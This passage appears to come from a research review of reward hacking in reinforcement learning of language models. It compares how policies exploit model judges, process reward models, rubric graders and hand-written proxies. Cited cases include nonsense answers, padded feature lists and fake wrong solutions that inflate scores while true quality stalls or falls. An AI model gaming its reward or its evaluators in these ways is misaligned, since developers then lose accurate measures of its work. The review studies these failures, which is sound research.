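These rates predict the training results better than accuracy does, but not well. R1-Distill-Verifier has the highest average rate of the four judges used in training. However, fine-tuning had halved its acceptance of gibberish, and the policy still used gibberish to exploit it. The policy did not exploit General-verifier, which accepted gibberish more often. The untrained judge was not exploited either, although it accepted almost as many empty symbols as its fine-tuned version.

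Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained judge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy did exploit the fine-tuned judge, whose flaws look similar in the table. Chance may have played a part. When Lyu and colleagues retested both judges with a smaller policy on hard problems, it exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained judge in one run.

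### Judges that give only a verdict

The two xVerify judges, which are discriminative, meaning they output only a verdict, accepted almost none of the fake answers. The other judges are generative and write out their reasoning before deciding. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the backup judge and compared its training reward with GPT-4o's score at seven checkpoints between steps 50 and 550. The gap never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. By step 550, the policy solved 21.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint of the policy trained with the checker alone.

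The researchers offer two explanations. A judge that reasons in writing gives the policy more to manipulate, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning that determines the verdict. The "{" example fits this explanation. They also suggest that training a model only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Size doesn't explain the resistance, because the smaller xVerify, with half a billion parameters, did at least as well against the fake answers.

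No one has directly tested either explanation, which would require training the same model on the same data in both formats. The xVerify judges also differ from the others in their training data. Two of the three generative judges showed no sign of being hacked during training on DeepScaleR, so written reasoning alone does not make a judge fail. The xVerify run does show that a policy can train against a soft verifier for 100 steps past the point where another soft verifier failed, with almost no overoptimization.

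### A judge without a reference answer

A model judge given the reference answer only has to compare two answers, but a judge without it has to work out whether the answer is correct and may accept a plausible mistake. Zhou studied judges without reference answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each iteration, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and trained the model on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The training used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

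Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. This kept accuracy low on problems that the model could otherwise solve. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy, measured by exact match with the reference answers, barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

By the end, the judge's pass rate was about 74 percentage points higher than the true accuracy. About 51 points of this gap existed before training, and self-play added the other 23. In five-iteration runs on a smaller test set, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. This is overoptimization in the sense that the gold score stalled, though it did not collapse as it did for Huang and colleagues.

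As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact-match check and kept the data and algorithm the same. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdict raised the judge's pass rate by 14 points. Training on exact match raised accuracy by about three points and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than one point. This rules out preference optimization itself as the cause of the inflation.

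The control can't show how an exact-match reward might be gamed, because exact match is also the gold score. This is a small concern for GSM8K, because its final answers are integers and so are rarely disputable.

### Why the gap cannot exceed one minus accuracy

Let $c$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $m$ its false negative rate. The judge then accepts a share $p$ of the answers:

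$$p = c(1-m) + (1-c)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - c = (1-c)f - cm \;\le\; (1-c)f \;\le\; 1-c$$

The inequalities hold because $cm$ can't be negative and $f$ can't exceed 1. Before self-play, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. Self-play raised the gap to 0.735. The maximum is 0.79, which the gap would reach if the judge accepted every answer.

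The same bound holds for programs. It makes the gap depend on the policy as well as on the verifier. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it solved 83.6% of the problems in a varied version of the dataset. The gap after self-play was then only 0.086, against a ceiling of 0.164, because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. It still accepted 54% of them. This result comes from a single seed.

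On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy answered 89% of questions truthfully and the gap was slightly negative (−0.041). Hard problems alone don't produce a large gap. On the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset, Qwen3-4B reached 63.7% accuracy with reasoning, and the gap before any training was 0.086. A judge may look safe with a capable policy but fail badly when the same policy is given problems it mostly gets wrong.

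### Mistakes that convince other judges

The wrong answers that emerged from self-play had a tidy structure and arithmetic errors, unlike "{". They were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training. Zhou showed them to judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted, for the seed with the weakest effect.

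| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge became easier to fool, including models from other developers. A second judge would therefore share much of the error and be a poor gold score here. Using the three-model panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers approved unanimously from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

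*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) supports these findings with reinforcement learning on the same dataset. Judges with no special training for the task were easy to exploit, and the hacks were again ordinary wrong solutions, which a filter for strange symbols and gibberish would not catch.

The effect does not always occur, however. In five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, differing only in random seed, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B. When judging its own answers, it initially accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, so training had fewer accepted wrong answers to reinforce.

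### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt.

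In this procedure, the judge writes a reference answer. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false positive rate can't exceed the judge's error rate, which was about 7%. In a stricter version, the judge doesn't see the policy's answer. Zhou used this version as the training reward with three seeds, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

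The artificial set-up makes this remedy more effective. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because the required format kept the policy from reasoning. In ordinary self-training, the judge and the policy would be closer in ability and might share more mistakes.

Zhou found the same effect on code without suppressing reasoning or doing any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without seeing any tests. Hidden unit tests determined the true pass rate. For a single program, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge picked the best of 16, the difference grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

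Having the judge answer first helped only judges that could solve the problems. It cut the difference from 38 points to 23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among the same programs, but raised it from 59 to 64 with the original 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The wording of the prompt mattered even more for some models. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate was 11 points below the true rate with a strict instruction and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

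### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually without seeing the reference answer. The step scores are meant to give more detailed feedback than a single verdict. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, either with an answer check or with the product of the step scores as the only reward.

The policy trained on the answer check solved 71.11% of GSM8K problems, and the one trained on the process reward model solved 31.16%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, they solved 39.8% and 14.2%. The GSM8K figures are the final scores of two separately trained policies, although Gupta and Joshi print them with an arrow between them, which could suggest a decline during one run.

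Other results in the paper make the difference look less general. It nearly vanished with a 7-billion-parameter policy, at 92.33% against 92.00%. The larger policy may have been less prone to reward hacking, but it was also trained with LoRA, unlike the smaller one, and that may have kept it closer to its starting point. The gap was also small with Math-Shepherd, another process reward model. The policy trained on it reached 36.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for the answer check.

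Agrawal and colleagues also tried using the process reward model only when every response to a problem failed the answer check. This brought the small policy back to 71.00% on GSM8K. When they trained only on problems that an earlier policy had failed on every attempt, the process reward model led to 64.5% on GSM8K, against 49.4% for the answer check. An answer check that rejects every response gives the policy nothing to learn from, so an exploitable reward can still be more useful for a while.

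*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used the same process reward model and the same small policy on AIME 2024 problems, but took the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Part of the fault lies with using the lowest score, because one harmless sentence then beats a long attempt that contains any mistake. The paper also did not include a comparison with an answer check, which would have given a policy this weak very little to learn from.

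Policies can start hacking even closely matched process reward models at different points in training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two that differ only in whether they learned to score steps from human labels. Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack both, but with the one trained without human labels, it started much later and stayed closer to its starting policy.

### Softness and error rates in these comparisons

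Zhou's comparison can't separate the effect of softness from the effect of error rate, because the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training, whereas an exact match on integers accepts almost none.

The hybrid verifiers are better matched. On DeepScaleR, about 0.5% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong, compared with 1.4% for the hybrid with the untrained judge and 1.7% for the hybrid that failed. Only one hybrid failed although the two were almost equally accurate, so neither softness nor the initial error rate explains the result. The specific mistakes a judge makes, and whether the policy happens to find them, seem to matter more.

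We also cannot tell from these experiments how many times faster a judge fails. In the runs with only an answer checker, the training reward and the gold score never separated, so there is no onset of overoptimization to compare with the judge's. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, on mathematics problems with short, reliable reference answers, a checker is safer from exploitation than a small generative judge or a judge with no reference answer. None of the judges that supplied rewards in the two main studies had more than 14 billion parameters. The policies were also much alike. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, 44 used a Qwen model, and in Zhou's experiments the Gemma and Llama policies exploited their judges less consistently or less severely than the Qwen policies.

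## Judges compared with test suites and hand-written checkers outside mathematics

An answer checker for mathematics almost never accepts a wrong answer, so a model judge that replaces it can hardly be more difficult to exploit. In other fields, a program often measures only part of what its designer wants. In comparisons on access control and programming, policies exploited some hand-written checkers, while some model-based rewards trained policies about as well as an exact reward or unit tests did.

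### An access-control task with a computable true reward

Arunkumar and colleagues trained language models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The system has an ordered list of rules about ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations, and applies the first rule that matches. Each model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences.

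The ten features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can list the decision for every combination and work out which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Suppose the only rule blocks unauthenticated interns who send credentials. When it blocks a request, the minimal sufficient reason is the role, the authentication level and the presence of credentials.

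The true reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these reasons:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites eight features, including the three that matter, has $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.55. The formula also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. A fixed program finds the cited features by matching phrases, so the reward is exact only if the program identifies them correctly.

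The researchers then built seven flawed verifiers, each of which changes one part of this calculation:

- An outcome-only check rewards the explanation for stating the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- A sufficiency proxy rewards the cited features for how far they guarantee the decision and deducts nothing for irrelevant ones.
- A recall-only proxy uses $R$ and leaves out $P$.
- Extraction noise randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
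- A coarse taxonomy treats related features as one, such as three properties of the data being sent.
- A stale rule list lacks one of the current rules.
- A model judge, Claude Haiku, replaces the program that finds the cited features.

The judge is the only soft component. It just lists the features that the text cites, and the original formula computes the reward from that list.

### Selection error and optimism

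Selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and the researchers count a tie as half an error. They measure optimism by the signed gap, the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward, which is negative for a pessimistic verifier. The table applies both measures to three invented explanations of a decision that depends on three features.

| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency proxy | Outcome-only check | True reward minus 0.3 |
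|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cites the three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| **Selection error** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Signed gap** | 0 | +0.12 | +0.22 | −0.30 |

The sufficiency proxy ranks the padded explanation above the partial one (a full error) and ties it with the best one (half an error), for a total of 1.5 errors in three pairs. The outcome-only check ties all three pairs, which gives the same selection error. In training, however, the policy would learn nothing from the outcome-only check's equal scores, whereas under the sufficiency proxy it could safely earn full reward by citing everything. The constant offset in the last column is harmless.

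### Results of training on each verifier

The policy was Qwen3-4B, first fine-tuned on example explanations. Each run then took 150 steps with group-relative advantages like those of GRPO. The table gives the final true reward on 96 explanations for rule lists that the policy had not trained on. The starting value was 0.731. Two figures in a cell come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without an update | Final true reward |
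|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Stale rule list | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
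| Outcome-only check | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only proxy | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The clearest overoptimization occurred with two hand-written programs, the sufficiency proxy and the recall-only proxy. In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy's score on the held-out explanations reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with more features, going from 6.0 per explanation early in training to 7.5 at the end, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second run. The explanations did not become longer, so monitoring length would not have revealed the change. The recall-only proxy led to the same behaviour, and its score was 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692.

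The outcome-only check failed in a different way. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

The policy trained with the model judge finished at 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average of the two exact-reward runs. The researchers had informally expected it to do worse, because at the start of training the judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. But on the texts the researchers had written for the audit, the judge ranked well and scored slightly too low. The signed gap between a verifier's scores and the true reward therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the verifier.

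Whether a verifier is optimistic also predicts the kind of failure better than the amount of damage. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the exact-reward average minus a run's final true reward. They relate it to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update, and find a slope of 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Fitting their published results to selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, mainly because the outcome-only check had a high selection error but seldom changed the policy. The 15% noise had almost the same selection error as the recall-only proxy and did at least as much total damage, but it didn't teach the policy to exploit the reward.

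### Which findings replicated

The researchers rewrote the training code for a different framework and repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency proxy again caused damage in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The proxy-trained policies again cited more features than those trained on the exact reward. Under the same settings, the recall-only proxy caused more damage than the sufficiency proxy (0.122 versus 0.083). The slope was again steeper for optimistic verifiers, although the interval for the ratio of the two slopes was 1.0 to 10.5.

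The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency proxy was 0.218 on the original system and between 0.017 and 0.096 on the new one. Differences in the number of trained parameters and in numerical precision did not explain the gap. The starting policy had some influence. With longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the damage to Phi-3.5-mini rose from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087.

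One could easily mistake an unstable optimizer for an exploited verifier. An earlier version of the training method used a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update. One run with that version collapsed to 0.401 even though it trained on the exact reward, where the verifier had no flaw to exploit. Under 15% noise, the true reward fell to 0.083, compared with 0.678 under the final method.

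The result for the judge is the least certain part of the study. It comes from one judge and one seed, and the researchers report no second run on the new system. No policy had more than about 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found wording that misled the judge. The run was also short, at 150 steps. In the mathematics experiments of Huang and colleagues, the judge that failed did so between steps 200 and 450. Still, 150 steps were enough for the same policy to exploit two programs.

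### Judges that predict unit-test results

On programming problems, a judge can replace a test suite by predicting whether each test would pass. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used this design in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* to compare verifiers on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded the model for the share of tests passed. For the gold score, they ran unit tests on the model's solutions to 90 other problems.

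They first trained on real test results with random errors added. In one version, they inverted all the results in a group of responses with probability $p$. Inverting a group reverses the sign of all its advantages, so the expected update is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, or 60% of it at $p = 0.2$. Late in training, the policy averaged 0.890 with clean tests, 0.884 with $p = 0.2$, 0.870 with $p = 0.3$, 0.806 with $p = 0.4$ and 0.355 with $p = 0.5$. With 90 validation problems and three to six seeds per setting, the true loss at $p = 0.2$ could be as large as 2.9 points.

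At the same error rate, errors that inverted single responses did more harm than errors that inverted whole groups, because they change the ranking within a group. With a 10% error rate, the best validation score was 0.864 for single-response errors and 0.891 for whole-group errors. Most of a judge's mistakes presumably fall on single responses, so tolerance for inverted groups is weak evidence of tolerance for a judge's mistakes.

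The researchers then replaced test execution with a language model judge, which took the policy's code and each test as input and predicted whether the test would pass. They trained one policy with Qwen3-4B as the judge and another with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the reward | Best validation score | Step of best score | Final validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.487 | – | 0.487 |
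| Unit tests, four seeds | 0.900 | 209 on average | 0.884 |
| 30B judge, one seed | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge, one seed | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

The larger judge's final score was only 1.5 points below that of the unit tests, whose four runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A model judge can thus support about 260 steps of training on code with little loss in score. The gap between the two judges was much larger. Size may not be the only reason, since the larger judge was also released later and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

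### Whether the smaller judge was hacked or merely inaccurate

The curves suggest hacking, because the 4B judge's scores kept rising after the share of tests passed peaked at step 39 and began to fall. Random errors alone shouldn't cause this reversal if the judge still scored correct code higher on average. The best score of 0.704 is also well below the 0.817 that policies reached when the researchers inverted 40% of groups.

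However, the rising curve comes from the training problems and the falling one from the validation problems, so overfitting to the 374 training problems might produce the same pattern. Validation scores can also fall without a judge. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on clean unit tests, its validation score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training.

Inaccuracy alone could account for much of the shortfall. The 4B judge recognized more than 90% of passing tests but had lower precision than the larger judge. Its F1 score, computed here from the precision and recall of its verdicts, was between 0.72 and 0.85. That score can't show whether the judge was somewhat inaccurate or useless, because a judge that predicted a pass every time would score 0.79 if the policy's code passed 65% of its tests. Such a judge would give the policy nothing to learn from or exploit.

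The researchers also did not measure the two judges on the same programs. They measured each judge's precision on the output of the policy it trained, and precision falls when fewer programs are correct, even if the judge stays the same. The surviving records don't show which of two reward rules the judge runs used for missing or failing code. Determining whether the policy hacked the 4B judge would require running both judges on a shared set of programs and examining the wrong ones that the 4B judge accepted. Without that test, this run is evidence that a weak judge trains a poor policy, but only suggestive evidence of hacking.

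### Learned reward models in place of tests

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same code policies on unit tests and on reward models, using GRPO on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
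| Unit tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler, the researchers' own | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Training with two of the reward models improved the policy less than training with the tests did, and training with one improved it more. Size doesn't explain the order, since a version of CodeScaler with 1.7 billion parameters brought the smaller policy to 35.4%, ahead of both SkyworkRM with 8 billion and AceCodeRM with 7 billion. The training data are a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues had trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the unit tests, collected the programs it wrote during training, and trained CodeScaler to score those that passed every test above those that didn't. CodeScaler's training data therefore came from the same kind of policy it would later score, and the tests determined which programs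 were labeled correct.

A program also gave zero reward to any response without a single block of syntactically valid code. All other responses received the reward model's score, converted to a positive number. Adding this procedure to SkyworkRM raised the smaller policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Some of the reward model's apparent weakness therefore came from how it received and scored invalid code.

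These final scores don't show whether the policies exploited the weaker reward models, because a reward model that gives a poor training signal can produce the same benchmark result as one that is exploited. On a larger set of 44,000 problems, the SkyworkRM run collapsed and its responses grew very long. Its training reward also fell quickly, so this was a training failure rather than overoptimization. With AceCodeRM, performance declined throughout training on the larger set, and with CodeScaler it reached 39.6%. CodeScaler's advantage over tests may also come from partial credit, since programs earned the test reward only if they passed every case.

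Reward models have had similar success on longer software tasks, in which a policy edits a real codebase to fix a reported problem. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting policy on tests alone, on their reward model alone, and on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks of this kind, the policy trained on tests solved 51.8% and the one trained on both solved 54.8%. The policy trained on the reward model alone made faster progress at first but weaker progress later. On four other benchmarks, it scored within about 1.3 points of the policy trained on tests alone.

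Their combined reward limits what a policy can gain from exploiting the reward model. A solution that passes the tests earns 1 plus the model's score, and a finished one that fails earns only the score, which is between 0 and 1. A failing solution can therefore never earn more than a passing one. The hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues had no such limit, because their judge could give full reward to an answer the checker had rejected.

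Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model can be good at picking the best solution and still be bad for training. Two of their early reward models improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was smooth with the first and collapsed with the second. The second was worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones in general, and its scores matched the actual chance of success less closely. Because it was worse on both measures, the comparison can't show which one caused the collapse.

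Their ranking measure, AUC, is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, so one minus AUC is a selection error. The final SWE-RM had a selection error of about 0.22 on solutions from two policies. It trained its policy well, even though this error is slightly higher than the 0.209 of the sufficiency proxy that Arunkumar and colleagues' policies exploited. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because AUC pools solutions to different tasks while training compares attempts at the same task. Even so, there is no reason to expect one level of selection error to be safe for every task.

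A program can also score code without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five code rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* and found that a static check, which examines the program's text, was a strong alternative to tests. It improved three of the four models they trained and cut training time by up to half for some. Good results without running the code are therefore not evidence that a model's judgement is needed.

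### Comparison with the mathematics results

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The answer checkers in the mathematics experiments mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, which gave the policy nothing to exploit. The sufficiency and recall-only proxies erred by ignoring irrelevant citations, which the policy could add at will. Both the checkers and the proxies are programs, so the type of verifier can't explain why only the checkers were safe. It matters more whether the verifier misses something the policy can easily do.

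The difficulty of the judge's task also seems to matter. Claude Haiku only had to find the features named in a short text, and it worked well. Zhou's judge had to decide whether a solution was correct without a reference answer, and the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Predicting what a program will do is also hard, and only the larger of the two judges Plesner and colleagues tried did it well enough. But an easy task is not enough to prevent exploitation, since the judge that accepted "{" in Huang and colleagues' experiments had the reference answer.

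The programming studies are biased in both directions. All of them use unit tests as the gold score, which favours policies trained on unit tests and can hide flaws that the training and gold tests share. But the best results for reward models come from the people who built those models and tuned them for the task. The access-control study avoids the first problem because its true reward does not depend on a test suite, but it includes only one run with a judge. The mathematics experiments remain stronger evidence that a policy can exploit a judge, since Huang and colleagues saw the same failure on three datasets. The access-control experiments better show that a policy can exploit a program just as readily, because the damage from the sufficiency proxy recurred across two models and two implementations.

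## Training runs against model judges and rubrics

Developers mostly use model judges for tasks that no program can score, such as answering a medical question well. Studies of these tasks can't train a second policy on an answer check for comparison, so they use a weaker judge to supply the reward and a more capable one to supply the gold score. Such studies can show how soon and how badly policies exploit a judge, but not whether policies would have taken longer to exploit a program. Their results also depend on the gold judge not sharing the training judge's weaknesses, and in one study it did share them.

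### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own weighted rubric. The four main runs differed only in subject and judge, and each used a small KL penalty and a single seed.

The researchers picked the judges by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its scientific ones, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects and made that error in about 5% of verdicts. It costs much more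 to run, which is one reason developers still train with weak judges.

Every 25 steps, the panel regraded the policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge marks criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ as met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject that criterion. With criterion weights $w_{i,k}$, the exploitation rate is the share of new credit that the whole panel rejects:

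$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the first, all three of its models reject the second, and two reject the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. Counting the third criterion too would raise it to 50%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

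With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

In science, most of the weak judge's new credits were already wrong at the first measurement, when the policy had had little time to learn what the judge overlooks. Only the later rise of 12 points could be learned exploitation, but the policy may instead have been running out of real improvements. The rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it also rises when there are fewer correct ones. For example, if wrong credits stay at 40 per checkpoint while correct ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67% without any new exploitation.

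The gold scores are therefore a useful check. The panel's score counts a criterion as met only if all three models accept it. In the medical run with the weak judge, this score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and was 36.0% at step 450, while the training reward kept rising. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then barely moved. By this measure, the policies mostly stopped improving but lost little of their gains.

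Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by the end of training. It lost about a fifth of its gain, based on the published scores, although the paper reports a quarter. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Training against even the weak judge therefore improved the policy overall, at least on this benchmark.

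More capable policies also exploited the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies also earned higher panel scores. The 32-billion-parameter policy's panel score was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400, so that run shows no overoptimization if the term is defined as a falling gold score.

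### What the judges got wrong

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, for example by listing items without the required explanation of each. In 35%, it had credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it had accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

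Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may actually be mistakes by the panel. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, compared with 79.4 to 81.3 for the panel models. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

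Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The impossibility proof by Moya and colleagues implies that no signal based only on the policy and the rubric can work in every case, but this one could still help developers decide when to stop training.

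### A steeper decline with the same weak judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to benchmark prompts outside the training data.

On the medical benchmark, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science benchmark, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. The gold scores of both smaller policies also fell after peaking.

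The peaks come at about the same step as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, even though the learning rate was about four times lower. But both studies used GPT-4o-mini and the same collection of rubrics, so they aren't independent estimates of how long a judge remains useful during training. Wang and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of divergence by planting biases in a judge.

Yang and colleagues then kept the same judge but ignored a random part of every rubric at each step, so that no criterion earned reward every time. When they ignored about half of the criteria, the largest policy's gold score in science fell by 16.4 points from its peak, instead of 21.5. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from rewarding the same criteria repeatedly, which a program can also do.

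The gains from this method are less certain in medicine. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they ran the method twice with the 4-billion-parameter policy, the average late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without it, so the whole gain could be chance.

### Why a better judge did not cure a faulty rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the starting policy with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it.

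The rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
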